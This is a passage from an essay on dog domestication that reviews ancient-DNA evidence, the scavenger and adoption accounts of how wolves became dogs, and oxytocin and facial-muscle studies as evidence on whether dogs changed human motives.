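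Marsh and colleagues suggest that dogs spread across Europe from about 16,000 years ago with the Epigravettians, a people who eventually replaced the Magdalenians in much of northern Europe. The humans at Gough's Cave had no detectable Epigravettian ancestry. Their dog, or its ancestors, would therefore have passed from one group to the other without the two groups having enough children together for us to detect.

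Parts of this account are uncertain. Marsh and colleagues assign Kesslerloch to the Epigravettians, while Bergström and colleagues assign it to the Magdalenians, which would leave fewer early dogs linked to the Epigravettians. A possible dog from Erralla in Spain is about 17,000 years old, which may be too early to fit the account. Marsh and colleagues acknowledge that dogs could have spread through other networks. But some exchange looks likely on either assignment, because genetically similar dogs lived with different peoples. DNA cannot show whether a dog was given away, was stolen, or wandered into another group's camp and stayed. If people did hand dogs over, they were already treating them as something they could give away, and people would have had much of the control by 14,300 years ago.

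Later dogs often moved with their people. In *Genomic evidence for the Holocene co-dispersal of dogs and humans*, Zhang, Scarsbrook and colleagues compared 73 ancient dog genomes, 17 of them new, with the ancestry of people from the same regions, from Eastern Europe to eastern Siberia. A dog from Khatystyr Cave in south-eastern Siberia, dated to about 9,700 years ago, was closely related to one from Zhokhov Island in the Arctic Ocean, and the human populations of the two regions were related too. In north-western China, dogs with western ancestry appeared by about 3,900 years ago, as herders and their dogs spread east across the steppe. Dogs at two sites in Gansu province had between 15 and 35 percent western ancestry.

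The ancestry of dogs and people did not always match. The hunter-gatherers at Veretye, and later people at Botai in Kazakhstan, were genetically closer to western populations, but roughly three quarters of their dogs' ancestry, or a little less, came from the Arctic. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hunter-gatherer groups in northern Eurasia probably exchanged dogs as well as taking their own with them when they moved.

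In LMU's *Paleogenomics* (2025), a press statement from the university in Munich, Lachie Scarsbrook drew a stronger conclusion. He said that instead of just adopting local dogs, people have kept "a distinct sense of ownership" towards their own for at least 11,000 years. A genome cannot show a sense of ownership, and in Europe many people did adopt local dogs. When farmers from Southwest Asia moved there, the early farming groups typically kept at least 70 to 80 percent of their Southwest Asian ancestry. Bergström and colleagues found much lower shares in most of the dogs from farming communities:

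- 21 to 25 percent in three dogs from Scotland
- 33 to 34 percent in three from Croatia and Serbia
- 40 percent in one from Spain
- 66 percent in one from Greece

The farmers evidently took in many of the hunter-gatherers' dogs. The dogs that European settlers later brought to the Americas, however, almost completely replaced the native ones. Newcomers do not seem to have always kept to the dogs they brought.

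### One origin or two?

Europe has the oldest confirmed dogs, but European wolves were probably not their ancestors. Bergström and colleagues found that the Kesslerloch dog and other European dogs from before farming were genetically closer to Ice Age wolves from Siberia than to the European wolves of their own time. The Kesslerloch dog's lineage therefore probably did not begin with the people and wolves at that site.

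No living wolf population is clearly the closest relative of dogs, so many researchers think the ancestral population died out. *Japanese wolves are most closely related to dogs* identified an extinct wolf from Japan as the closest known relative, though it is not necessarily the ancestor of dogs.

Dogs do not all have the same wolf ancestry. Bergström, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Grey wolf genomic history reveals a dual ancestry of dogs*, proposed that dogs descend from at least two wolf populations. In their model, every dog has some ancestry from an eastern source, probably in eastern Eurasia, and some dogs also have ancestry from a western source, perhaps in Southwest Asia. The western share is largest in early farming-era dogs from Southwest Asia, where it reaches about half, and smaller in European dogs from the same era and later.

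This could have happened in two ways. Dogs might have arisen twice, once in the east and once in the west, and the two populations later interbred. Or dogs might have arisen once, in the east, and mated with local wolves after reaching Southwest Asia.

The 2026 data rule out an older version of the two-origin theory, which held that Europe's Palaeolithic dogs came entirely from a separate domestication. The Kesslerloch dog shares more genetic drift with a Basenji than a wolf does, which would not be the case if European dogs had descended from separate wolves. Bergström and colleagues also tested whether eastern ancestry alone, represented by the 9,500-year-old Zhokhov dog, could explain each early European dog. It fitted or nearly fitted every one, but they could not exclude a small western contribution at Kesslerloch.

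A second domestication in Southwest Asia remains possible, but Marsh and colleagues consider interbreeding more likely. The 15,800-year-old dog from Pınarbaşı already shared some genetic variants with Near Eastern wolves. The wolf share was highest in a dog from Tel Hreiz in Israel about 7,000 years ago, at 13.5 or 19 percent depending on the method, and was below 5 percent in dogs from Ashkelon, also in Israel, by 2,300 years ago. These figures are lower than the half in the earlier model partly because Marsh and colleagues counted only wolf ancestry beyond what the Pınarbaşı dog had. A contribution that stayed largely in one region and then faded suggests that dogs mated with local wolves, though two separate domestications followed by interbreeding could leave much the same trace. Nobody has found a Southwest Asian dog with no eastern ancestry, which would be strong evidence for a second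 origin.

The oldest western dogs also have ancestry that neither paper fully explains. One model estimated that the Gough's Cave dog had 17.6 percent Near Eastern wolf ancestry, but the model fitted poorly, and Marsh and colleagues could not identify the source. Almost every other dog in the world, including the dingo, is genetically closer to a Scandinavian dog from 7,800 years ago than to the Kesslerloch dog. Either the Kesslerloch dog's ancestors split off early from those of other dogs, or they mixed with a lineage that had.

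How many times dogs arose affects how much we can conclude from their success. People and wolves shared Eurasia for tens of thousands of years. If dogs arose only once in that time, the relationship may have depended on unusual luck. Two independent origins would suggest that it formed more easily.

Outside the Near East, dogs acquired little or no wolf ancestry afterwards, even though they lived in the same regions as wolves for more than 15,000 years. Pigs and cattle, by contrast, interbred extensively with wild boar and aurochs after people brought them to Europe. Something was already keeping dogs and wolves from interbreeding by the late Ice Age. People may have killed or driven off wolves that came near their dogs, or the dogs may have preferred one another. The genomes do not show which explanation is right, although only the first would have given humans much control over which dogs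 bred.

### Wolves on an island

People may also have kept wolves that had nothing to do with the origin of dogs. Stora Karlsö is an island of 2.5 square kilometres in the Baltic Sea, about 80 kilometres from the Swedish mainland, where seal hunters and fishers used a cave for thousands of years. *Gray wolves in an anthropogenic context on a small island* (Girdland-Flink, Bergström and colleagues, 2025) reports DNA from two animals found in the cave, one about 4,700 years old and the other about 3,200. Both were wolves with no statistically significant sign of dog ancestry, though the data were too limited to rule out a small amount.

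The island has no native land mammals, and archaeologists have found no wolf bones at sites of the same periods on Gotland, the larger island next to it. Both wolves had eaten a lot of seafood. The younger one was small and had a damaged foreleg that probably made it harder to move. It also had less genetic diversity than any of 72 other ancient wolves, which could mean that people had bred a small captive group for generations. But some wild wolves today have equally low diversity because their populations have shrunk.

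Researchers dispute how the wolves reached the island. In a letter to the journal, Janssens and Mech argued that the wolves more likely crossed the ice on their own and lived mainly on seals. They also pointed out that one of the ice crossings used for comparison was about 140 kilometres long, not 70. In their *Reply to Janssens and Mech* (2026), Girdland-Flink and colleagues accepted the correction but noted that the southern Baltic rarely freezes solidly enough for a crossing. The older wolf also seems to have eaten fish more than seals, and the island has no shallow rivers where a wolf could easily catch fish. They still think it more likely that people brought the wolves, but concede that the wolves could have come by themselves. The Francis Crick Institute's press statement, *Ancient wolves on remote Baltic Sea island reveal link to prehistoric humans*, went further and quoted Girdland-Flink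 as saying that the wolves could have reached the island only by boat.

If people did take them there, humans could live with wolves, and perhaps feed them, without the wolves becoming part of the dog lineage. These two wolves lived more than 10,000 years after the first known dogs, so they cannot show how the first dogs came about, but they make it more plausible that Ice Age hunters also sometimes kept wolves. Such wolves would be very hard to recognise today, because their DNA would look like that of any other wolf.

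### Before the first known dog

The dog from Pınarbaşı gives only a minimum age for dogs. Eastern and western dogs had already separated by the time it lived, and the dog from Kesslerloch was already closer to later European dogs than to Asian ones. Bergström and colleagues think it reasonable to place domestication several thousand years before 14,200 years ago, to leave time for such differences to develop. No confirmed dogs are known from the period between domestication and the Pınarbaşı dog, and the length of that period is unknown. Greger Larson, senior author on the skull study, said in a University of Exeter statement that the earliest phases of dog domestication "are still hidden from view".

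This is the period that matters for premise 1. By the time people were burying puppies at Pınarbaşı, they and dogs may have lived together for hundreds of generations, so the burials are poor evidence of how the two first met. Most of the oldest remains also come from Europe, while the eastern source population probably lived far away. Bergström and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results where dogs were first domesticated or how many times.

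Older bones would help, but they might not settle whether wolves or people began the relationship. Wolves may have scavenged around camps, or people may have raised pups taken from dens. A wolf that lived on leftovers and one that people fed by hand could both have been small, eaten much the same food as the people nearby, and left their bones in the same cave.

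## Whether wolves came to people or people raised wolves

Researchers have two main explanations for how some wolves became dogs. In the scavenger account, bolder wolves fed on what people left around their camps and evolved into dogs before anyone bred them. In the adoption account, people took wolf pups from dens and raised them, and dogs descend from the tamest. The scavenger account dominated for many years, as *A new future for dog breeding* notes, but *The Role of Socialisation in the Taming and Management of Wild Dingoes* describes adoption as gaining ground. Serpell (2021) called the scavenger account "untenable" in *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?*. He has favoured adoption since the 1980s, but his review covers the objections to both.

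### The scavenger account

Serpell traces the idea to a story in *Man Meets Dog* (1953), a popular book by the animal behaviourist Konrad Lorenz. Lorenz imagined wild canids following bands of hunters some 50,000 years ago for bones and offal. The animals were a nuisance, but they made noise whenever a large predator came near, so the hunters stopped chasing them off and began leaving them food. Over many generations the animals grew bolder and began joining the hunt. Lorenz thought most dogs descended from jackals, which are natural scavengers, and Serpell suspects that this mistake influenced the story.

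Raymond and Lorna Coppinger gave the best-known modern version of the idea that wolves came to people in 2001, drawing on their observations of dogs that live on rubbish dumps in Africa and Latin America. Their explanation depends on flight distance, which is how close a person can get before an animal runs away. In their account, wolves with a short flight distance got more of the food people threw away, so calmness spread. People noticed only later that these animals could warn of danger or track game, and began to favour the useful ones, still without planning to create a new kind of animal.

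Millions of free-ranging dogs live on human waste today. The best evidence that Ice Age camps could also feed wild animals comes from foxes. Baumann, Bocherens and colleagues (2020), in *Fox dietary ecology as a tracer of human impact on Pleistocene ecosystems*, used isotopes to reconstruct the diets of 38 foxes from caves in south-western Germany. Ten had eaten about 46 percent reindeer and a similar share of rodents. Foxes cannot kill reindeer, and no other predator in the study had this diet, so the foxes were probably not following wolves or lions to their kills. People, however, carried whole reindeer back to the caves and butchered them there. All ten foxes date from after modern humans reached the region about 42,000 years ago. Before then, Neanderthals lived there in smaller numbers.

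The foxes probably ate human leftovers regularly for years, but a fox needs much less food than a wolf. Baumann and colleagues also analysed 19 wolf bones from the same two cultural periods as the ten foxes, and none showed the reindeer-and-rodent diet.

### Whether there was enough meat

Serpell's main objection is that Ice Age people were too few and too scattered to feed a population of wolves. He cites estimates of 2 to 8 million people across Africa, Europe, Asia and Australasia during the coldest period, at densities of 2 to 12 per 100 square kilometres. Europe had fewer than 30,000 on average. To breed successfully, a wolf needs up to 6 or 7 pounds of meat a day, or about a tonne a year.

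The Coppingers' account begins with people creating a village, but the oldest confirmed dog is 15,800 years old and its lineage is older still. Larger, more settled communities with big refuse heaps appeared in Europe only after about 15,000 years ago, so the account can work only if temporary camps produced enough waste. Today's free-ranging dogs are a poor guide to whether they did, because most live near dense human populations with bad refuse collection. Even there, so many die that some populations would barely survive without strays joining them from people's homes.

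Hunters may also have been careful about what they left behind. The Koyukon of Alaska believe that wasting an animal brings bad luck, and they store meat where scavengers cannot reach it. Serpell thinks Ice Age hunters could have had similar rules. But recent customs are weak evidence about people who lived 20,000 years earlier, and the German foxes evidently did get at the reindeer.

Central and eastern Europe had some much richer sites, where people left huge piles of mammoth bones. Some archaeologists think the bones are the remains of hunts, while others think people collected them as building material because wood was scarce. Brumm, Germonpré and Koungoulos support the adoption account in *The human-initiated model of wolf domestication*, but they accept that wolves at these sites probably ate mammoth carcasses that human hunters had left. This is useful evidence for the scavenger account.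 However, the kill sites were some distance from the camps, and wolves may have come only after the hunters had gone, so they could have eaten very well without ever getting used to people.

### Living with bold wolves

Serpell also doubts that people would have tolerated wolves that had lost their fear but had no social bond with anyone. In Algonquin Park in Canada, four healthy wolves attacked people on five occasions between 1987 and 2000, after campers had fed them for weeks or months. On Fraser Island in Australia, the authorities received 279 reports of bad encounters with dingoes between 1996 and 2001, and classed 40 as major or catastrophic. In the worst, two dingoes that were used to people killed a nine-year-old boy. Historical records suggest that wolves without rabies killed about 600 people in northern Italy between the 15th and 19th centuries, and French archives record more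 than 3,000 fatal attacks over a slightly longer period, mostly by healthy wolves.

The French figure amounts to about six deaths a year across the country, so most wolves that lived near people killed nobody. Still, a band of a few dozen people with small children would have taken even a small risk seriously. Unlike campers in a national park, they could have speared any wolf that worried them. If they killed the threatening wolves and ignored the rest, as Hare and Woods suggest, the danger would have sped up the evolution of friendlier wolves. I think this is a good answer to Serpell, but it gives people a much more active part than "self-domestication" implies.

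In *An assessment of current wolf Canis lupus domestication hypotheses*, Mech and Janssens (2022) argue that wolves are generally too afraid of people to have domesticated themselves, and that raising pups by hand is the natural way around this fear. However, self-domestication through scavenging would require only a minority of unusually bold wolves, since selection acts on differences between individuals.

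### The adoption account

The scientist Francis Galton proposed the adoption account in 1865. Travellers had told him that people all over the world caught young animals and kept them as pets, and he saw no reason to think prehistoric people were different. Some of these pets would have pined, escaped or become a burden once they were no longer appealing. Those that grew attached to people and were easy to look after would have been treated better and been more likely to breed. Galton thought usefulness would help, but that people would also keep pets that were not useful.

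Germonpré, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2021), in *Mothering the Orphaned Pup*, apply this to wolves. In their version, male hunters brought pups back to camp and nursing women looked after them. The more sociable and playful pups bonded with the women and children. These bonds helped the pups survive to adulthood, and some had pups of their own. If people kept favouring the friendliest animals in each generation, their descendants could eventually have become dogs.

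The best evidence that people raised wolves is that recent hunter-gatherers raise wild canids, and sometimes breastfeed them. Serpell quotes the 18th-century explorer Samuel Hearne, who often saw Indigenous people in the far north of America take wolf pups out of their dens to play with them. They always put the pups back carefully, and sometimes painted the pups' faces with red ochre first. Adoption also explains how dogs came to work with people, since hunting and herding depend on a social bond that a wolf does not form merely by losing its fear of people at a rubbish heap.

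Wolf pups are hard to adopt because they form their main social attachments between about one and three weeks of age. After that they become increasingly afraid of strangers, and by five or six weeks they have difficulty bonding with anyone new. Modern wolf-raising programmes usually take pups at eight to ten days old, when they are still blind and need milk. Even then, many grow into difficult adults. The Coppingers concluded that Ice Age people could not have kept wolves as pets.

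Breastfeeding would have solved the problem of milk, and Serpell suggests that handling pups regularly in the den might have been enough to tame them. He adds that Ice Age wolves may have been less wary than modern ones, whose ancestors survived thousands of years of persecution by livestock farmers. But less wary wolves would help the scavenger account just as much, because more of them would have come to the camps, and Mech and Janssens's objection about fear would be weaker.

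There is also little direct evidence that people kept pets before dogs existed. Serpell points to a fox buried with two humans in Jordan between 17,000 and 14,000 years ago, and to the puppy from Bonn-Oberkassel. The puppy was seriously ill, probably with distemper, for at least six weeks before it died, and is unlikely to have lived that long without nursing. These finds suggest that some people cared about canids, but dogs already existed when the puppy was alive, and probably when the fox was.

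Pet-keeping is also far more widespread than domestication. The anthropologist James Downs asked why, if pet-keeping led to domestication, the two did not occur in the same places. Galton's answer was that only a few species have a suitable temperament. This explains why people did not domesticate every animal they kept, but not why wolves, which lived across most of Eurasia, seem to have become dogs only once or twice.

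### The dingoes that left

Aboriginal Australians raised dingo pups well into the 20th century, so the practice is well documented. Dingoes are related to the early dogs of East Asia. Seafarers brought the dingoes' ancestors to Australia more than 3,000 years ago, and they have lived wild there since. Brumm and colleagues collected descriptions of how people took pups from wild dens, usually at two to four weeks old. The Pitjantjatjara of central Australia timed these expeditions by the rising of the Pleiades, a star cluster. They ate most of the pups and kept a few, often those with unusual markings. Women breastfed the pups that were kept and carried them alongside their babies. People gave these pups names and places in the family, and grieved when they died.

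This devotion did not usually last. People stopped feeding the pups as they grew up, and one anthropologist described an elderly woman's dingoes as "the skinniest dogs I have ever seen". Most dingoes apparently returned to the wild to breed between the ages of one and two. Some communities did not want adult dingoes in camp, partly because the animals mated with close relatives. At Yarralin in northern Australia, people used a poison from an orchid to kill those that would not leave, then went back to the dens for more pups.

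People can therefore love and raise wild canids for a very long time without domesticating them. South-eastern Australia may have been a partial exception. Communities there were larger and more settled, with plenty of fish, and some of their tame dingoes lived well into adulthood. People buried many of them the way they buried humans, and two had fish remains in their stomachs. Most looked like wild dingoes, but a few had shorter, broader skulls, and researchers do not know why. The camps probably still needed new pups from the wild.

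Wolves could become dogs only if the ones people raised bred mainly with one another. Mech and Janssens say that neither of the older accounts explains how this happened. They suggest that people kept feeding peaceful wolves into adulthood, so the wolves stayed near the camp and mated with others raised the same way. Mitts-Smith, summarizing their argument, adds that feeding wolves by hand teaches them to connect food with people, which scavenging does not. This explanation is plausible, but most Aboriginal communities did not feed their adult dingoes.

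Brumm and colleagues therefore propose that the grown wolves did leave, but made their dens close to the camps. People who returned each spring would then have taken many of their pups from wolves that earlier generations of people had chosen and raised. Wolves sometimes go back to the same dens. On Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic, a biologist found wolves using the same two dens in 18 of the 20 years from 1987 to 2006. The mammoth sites would have suited repeated pup-taking, since large groups of people gathered there in the season when wolves had pups.

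The main physical evidence for this proposal was dog-like skulls from sites such as Goyet and Předmostí. Genome analysis has since shown that the main specimens were wolves outside the dog lineage. Brumm and colleagues had allowed that some early lineages might have died out, so the proposal could still be right, but no bones now clearly support it.

### Meat that people could not use

Feeding adult wolves takes a lot of meat. In *Excess protein enabled dog domestication during severe Ice Age winters*, Lahtinen, Clinnick and colleagues (2021) argue that northern hunters had meat to spare. Humans can get only about 20 percent of their energy from protein, and eating too much lean meat can make them ill or kill them. In an Ice Age winter there were few plants to eat and the game had little fat, so people would have had more protein than they could use, while wolves can live on lean meat for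 months.

To be cautious, Lahtinen and colleagues assumed that people could get as much as 45 percent of their energy from protein, a level that Arctic hunter-gatherers sometimes reach. Fat then has to provide the other 55 percent. Protein contains 17 kilojoules per gram and fat 38, so the energy left over from 100 grams of dried carcass is:

17 × protein − 38 × fat × 45/55

For example, suppose the carcass has 80 grams of protein and 15 grams of fat. The protein contains 1,360 kilojoules, of which people could use about 466, leaving 894 for wolves. Lahtinen and colleagues found a protein surplus in all the main prey of wolves except members of the weasel family. People who also had stored plants or oily fish could have eaten more of the lean meat, which would have reduced the surplus.

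The surplus of lean meat helps explain how people and wolves could have lived together, but it does not favour adoption over scavenging, because people could have fed the meat to pet wolves or left it on the ground. Serpell uses the surplus to explain how people fed their pets, but also argues that people left too little for scavengers. Both can be true only if people kept the extra meat away from wild wolves. Lahtinen and colleagues thought people had fed early dogs selectively, because the dogs' diet seemed to differ from people's, but they relied partly on research that counted the Goyet skull as a dog's.

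### Simulating the scavengers

Another objection to the scavenger account is that natural selection would have been too slow. Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection*, using the scavenging simulation that National Geographic described. It is an agent-based model, which tracks individual animals as they follow simple rules, and it covers the period from about 30,000 to 15,000 years ago.

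The simulation begins with 500 wolves and enough food for all of them. Each wolf has a tolerance of humans, *τ*, between 0 (very wolf-like) and 1 (very dog-like), and most start near 0. In one version, people supply a constant 15 percent of the food, and in the other, their share rises steadily from zero to 30 percent.

Each year, the wolves compete for human food first. More tolerant wolves tend to get earlier turns, and each wolf succeeds with a probability equal to its tolerance, *τ*. Wolves that get no human food then try for wild food and succeed with probability 1 − *τ*. Those that still have nothing starve. A wolf that gets one try at each kind of food therefore has a *τ*(1 − *τ*) chance of starving. The rules favour specialists, because this chance is 9 percent for a wolf with a tolerance of 0.1 or 0.9 but 25 percent for one with a tolerance of 0.5.

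The survivors can then breed. A pup's tolerance usually falls between its parents', with a little random variation, though one pup in a hundred gets a completely random value. If wolves choose mates at random, a rare tolerant wolf will usually mate with a wary one and have pups of intermediate tolerance, which are the most likely to starve. This makes it very hard for a separate tolerant population to form. Elzinga and colleagues therefore also ran the model with mate preference, in which females consider only males whose tolerance is within 0.2 of their own and tend to choose the most similar.

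They counted the population as having split if the wolves formed statistically distinct groups for at least 1,500 years in a row. This never happened without mate preference. With it, the results were:

| | Constant human food | Rising human food | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that split, standard settings | 66.2% | 82.2% | 74.2% |
| Median time until the split | 6,850 years | 8,976 years | 8,030 years |
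| Median length of the split | 2,990 years | 3,945 years | 3,425 years |
| Runs that split, wide range of settings | 3.5% | 10.0% | 6.7% |

So 15,000 years could have been enough if wolves preferred mates with a similar tolerance of people, but nobody knows whether they did. The splits were also often temporary. Their median length was 3,425 years, but it would have been about 7,000 if they had all lasted until the end of the simulation.

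The model cannot be used to test the other objections because it leaves out the problems they raise. It contains human food but no humans, so nobody kills a tolerant wolf for coming too close to a child. It also has no geography, so wolves never have to find a camp or follow it when people move. The 74.2 percent is the share of simulated populations that split under chosen conditions, not the probability that the scavenger account is true.

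The results strengthen the objection about food. The amount of human food had one of the largest effects on whether the population split, and more of it generally produced faster and longer-lasting splits. In the version with a constant supply, human leftovers could feed about 75 of the 500 wolves. If each wolf needs about a tonne of meat a year, feeding 75 would take more than 200 people, each leaving a kilogram of edible meat every day. An area large enough for 500 wolves might well have had that many people, but it is much less clear that they wasted that much meat. Elzinga and colleagues themselves say that the objection about scraps "may have substantial merit".

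### Evidence that could separate the accounts

The most useful discovery would be the remains of a series of animals from the dog lineage that lived before the Pınarbaşı dog. The adoption account would gain support if the earliest ones had survived injuries or illnesses that would have killed a wild wolf, or if their bones showed damage from being tied up. A diet of human leftovers without these signs would favour scavenging, although the isotope methods that Marsh and colleagues used cannot distinguish scraps from food given by hand.

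The ages of the animals may be less helpful as evidence, because the adoption account fits almost any mixture of ages. Brumm and colleagues expect that many of the wolves living with people were pups or juveniles, but they also expect to find adults, some of which people hunted. They point out that the bones of young pups rarely survive. Most of the wolf skulls at Předmostí came from adults about four to six years old, and Brumm and colleagues do not count this against adoption.

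Genomes from this period could show how soon dogs became separate from wolves. Brumm and colleagues' proposal implies that wolf DNA kept entering the dog population for a long time, because people went on taking pups from the wild. Early and lasting separation would fit better with scavenging wolves that preferred to mate with each other, or with Mech and Janssens's idea that people kept their wolves close by feeding them.

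Both accounts could be partly right. Wolves that scavenged near a camp might have denned nearby, where people could easily have taken their pups. People would then have started with calmer pups, and the scavengers' descendants would have gained the social bond with people that they otherwise lacked. In that case, it would be hard to say whether wolves or people started the process.

### Who selected whom

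Whichever account is right, people were doing the selecting, because a wolf's chances of leaving young depended on how well it suited life around humans. In the adoption account, people chose which pups to take, feed and keep as adults. In the scavenger account, people's leftovers gave calm wolves an advantage, and people probably killed some of the wolves that frightened them.

Neither account has wolves determining which humans left more children, or requires people to develop new motives. Serpell thinks people adopted pups because humans had already evolved to help care for one another's young, and sometimes extended this care to other species. If so, the motive predates dogs. In the simulation by Elzinga and colleagues, only the wolves can evolve.

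The best argument that wolves came to people starts from the fact that Ice Age people had no fences. An adult wolf could usually leave, as most dingoes did, so those that stayed must have been somewhat inclined to stay. Those wolves may also have kept apart from their wild relatives by choosing similar mates. *Being a Dog* mentions another theory, that wolves and people came together because their ways of hunting complemented each other. If wolves made hunting more successful, people had a reason to treat them well. However, Lahtinen and colleagues doubt that untamed wolves would have cooperated with hunters, and Elzinga and colleagues note that early hunters killed at close range and had less use for animals that could track wounded prey.

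Even if wolves approached first, foxes show that animals can live near people without becoming domesticated. Foxes were probably living on human leftovers about 42,000 years ago, long before the first known dog. People left cut marks on the jaw of one of the reindeer-eating foxes, most likely while taking its meat or fur. Foxes kept scavenging from people for thousands of years, but there is no sign that this domesticated them. Today's tame foxes come from Belyaev's deliberate breeding.

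Premise 1 is therefore plausible only in its weaker sense, that some wolves came to people before people began raising wolves, though the evidence does not establish this. The stronger sense, that the dogs' side determined which animals survived and bred, is probably false. Wolves' behaviour mattered, but humans and the conditions they created did most of the selecting, and mainly the wolves had to change.

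## Whether dogs changed human minds

In both accounts of how wolves became dogs, human motives stay the same. Premise 2 is that dogs changed what people want. A person's kindness to a dog is weak evidence for this, because kindness can come about in three ways.

Dogs may have changed people's circumstances, so that the same motives led to different acts. A hunter who gets more meat with a dog has a reason to feed it, but he still wants only the meat. Dogs may also have triggered a motive that people already had. The tenderness people feel toward a puppy may have evolved for babies. Or dogs may have created a new motive, so that people began to care about something their ancestors had not cared about.

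Only creating a motive is alignment in the strong sense. Triggering an existing one can still help a dog a great deal, and can even make its owner aligned with it by the ordinary definition, since the owner's goals now include the dog's welfare. But triggering works only if the other party already has a suitable motive, which is why some AI researchers want to give machines parental motives.

The distinction is less clear within a single lifetime, since a father who didn't want a puppy and then grows attached to it does acquire a new goal. But dogs have changed human minds in general, and not just those of many individual owners, only if the change passes from one generation to the next through genes or culture.

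### Oxytocin and the long gaze

The best-known evidence concerns oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, nursing and the bond between mothers and their young. In 2015, Nagasawa and colleagues proposed that dogs and their owners raise each other's oxytocin by looking into each other's eyes. *Dogs hijack the human bonding pathway* (MacLean and Hare, 2015) describes the experiment. Thirty owners, 24 of them women, spent half an hour with their dogs, and the researchers measured oxytocin in the owners' and dogs' urine before and after. Owners whose dogs gazed at them most had the largest rise, and the dogs' own oxytocin rose with it. Hand-raised wolves, tested with the people who had reared them, did not show this pattern.

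The researchers then gave a new group of dogs oxytocin through the nose. The female dogs gazed at their owners for longer, and the owners' oxytocin rose although nobody had given them any. This is better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed the dogs' oxytocin and then measured the owners'. The treatment did not have these effects with male dogs. A later experiment with Japanese breeds, *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner*, again found that oxytocin rose only in female dogs and their owners. The dogs' sex made no difference to how long they gazed, so something besides gaze must have played a part.

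Nagasawa and colleagues suggested that this loop supported the coevolution of dogs and humans. But comparing dogs with wolves can show evolution only in the animals, because the owners in both groups were humans with the same evolutionary past. MacLean and Hare's reading fits the evidence better. They think the loop originally evolved to bond mothers and children, and that dogs may have needed only to mimic the cues that make people look after their own young.

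Even the difference between dogs and wolves is doubtful. Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016), in *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*, reanalysed the data and noticed that women made up 82 percent of the dog owners but only 55 percent of the wolf owners. Earlier research had found that oxytocin rises in women after contact with their dogs but not in men. In the reanalysis, the owner's sex had a larger effect (*p* = 0.054) than the animal's species (*p* = 0.66). A *p*-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if no real difference existed. The *p*-value for sex is just above 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, while the *p*-value for species is far above it.

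The experiment also included only 11 wolves. Owners' oxytocin rose with the length of the animal's gaze among the dogs but not significantly among the wolves, which does not establish that the two species differ. When Kekecs and colleagues drew random samples of 11 from the dogs, 71 percent of the samples did not show the relationship either. They calculated that a proper comparison would need 44 wolves and 44 dogs.

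Fiset and Plourde (2015), in *Oxytocin-Gaze Positive Loop and the Coevolution of Human-Dog Bonds*, pointed out that all the dogs were adults. Dogs and owners might have learned to gaze at each other over their years together, rewarded by the release of oxytocin. Learning would also help explain why oxytocin rose only in the pairs that exchanged long gazes, though evolved traits often vary between individuals too. Fiset and Plourde were astonished to learn that at least one of the researchers had taken part with his own two dogs.

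Several later studies failed to find the rise in people's oxytocin. Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, asked 20 women to cuddle their dogs for 15 minutes. In other sessions, the women cuddled a dog they knew less well or a furry toy dog, or stroked their own dog with an artificial hand while facing away in dark glasses. Oxytocin varied greatly between women, and none of the sessions changed it consistently. Levels rose by at least a tenth in 13 of the women after they cuddled their own dogs, and in 12 after they cuddled the toy.

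In *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs' increased oxytocin release*, Wirobski, Range and colleagues (2021) studied 10 wolves and 11 dogs that had all been raised by hand and then lived in packs. Twelve women, who had either raised the animals or knew them from research, petted them through a fence for five minutes. Petting did not change the women's oxytocin, whether the animal was a dog or a wolf, and it did not raise the animals' oxytocin. In ten pet dogs, however, oxytocin was higher the longer their owners had petted them. Wirobski and colleagues conclude that life as a pet makes the difference. If so, a response that Nagasawa and colleagues traced to domestication may develop within one dog's lifetime.

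The results for children are slightly more favourable. In *Effects of Human-Animal Interaction on Salivary and Urinary Oxytocin in Children*, Gnanadesikan, King and colleagues (2024) brought 55 children aged eight to ten into a laboratory. On separate visits, the children spent time with their own dog, with an unfamiliar Labrador, or alone with toys. Their salivary oxytocin fell moderately on all three kinds of visit, but less when they were with a dog. Their urinary oxytocin hardly changed.

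Poor measurement may be hiding a real effect. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues report that urine samples gave inconsistent oxytocin values when the laboratory reanalysed them after months in storage, and nobody is sure how well levels in urine reflect levels in the brain. Blood studies have more often found a rise. *Psychosocial and Psychophysiological Effects of Human-Animal Interactions*, a 2012 review, describes a study in which women stroked and talked to their dogs for three minutes, and oxytocin rose in both the women and the dogs. In another, men's oxytocin fell after they came home to their dogs, but it fell further when they sat and read instead.

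If the positive results are right, dogs trigger a response that individual people were already capable of, and it lasts for perhaps an hour. To find out whether dogs changed humans over generations, researchers would have to compare people whose ancestors had kept dogs for different lengths of time, and none of these experiments did that.

### Eyebrows and baby faces

Dogs can raise their inner eyebrows, which makes their eyes look larger and makes them look like a sad child. *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (2019) traced this to a small muscle near the eye. The researchers dissected the heads of six dogs and four grey wolves and found that the facial muscles were much the same except around the eyes. The dogs routinely had the eyebrow muscle, while the wolves typically had only a few fibres of it in connective tissue. The researchers also measured how often and how strongly 27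 dogs and nine wolves made the movement when they met people, and concluded that the anatomy explained the difference between the species.

The attractive explanation is that people favoured dogs with expressive eyebrows, which spread the muscle that raises them. If so, human taste changed dogs' faces, but that taste would have had to exist already for the first dog that raised its eyebrows to benefit.

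Studies of dogs' wild relatives have since made even this less certain. Sexton, Diogo and colleagues (2024), in *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids*, concluded that the muscles behind these expressions do not seem to be unique to dogs. Anatomists have found a similar eyebrow muscle in African wild dogs, and *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too* (2024) reported the same ability in coyotes. de Souza‐Junior, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domestication*, extended the search to four wild species from the American tropics. Nobody bred any of these animals to look appealing. The common ancestor of the whole family may have had the muscle, and grey wolves may then have lost most of it while dogs kept it. People may still have preferred dogs with livelier eyebrows, but coyotes use the muscle on each other, so it did not need human preference to evolve.

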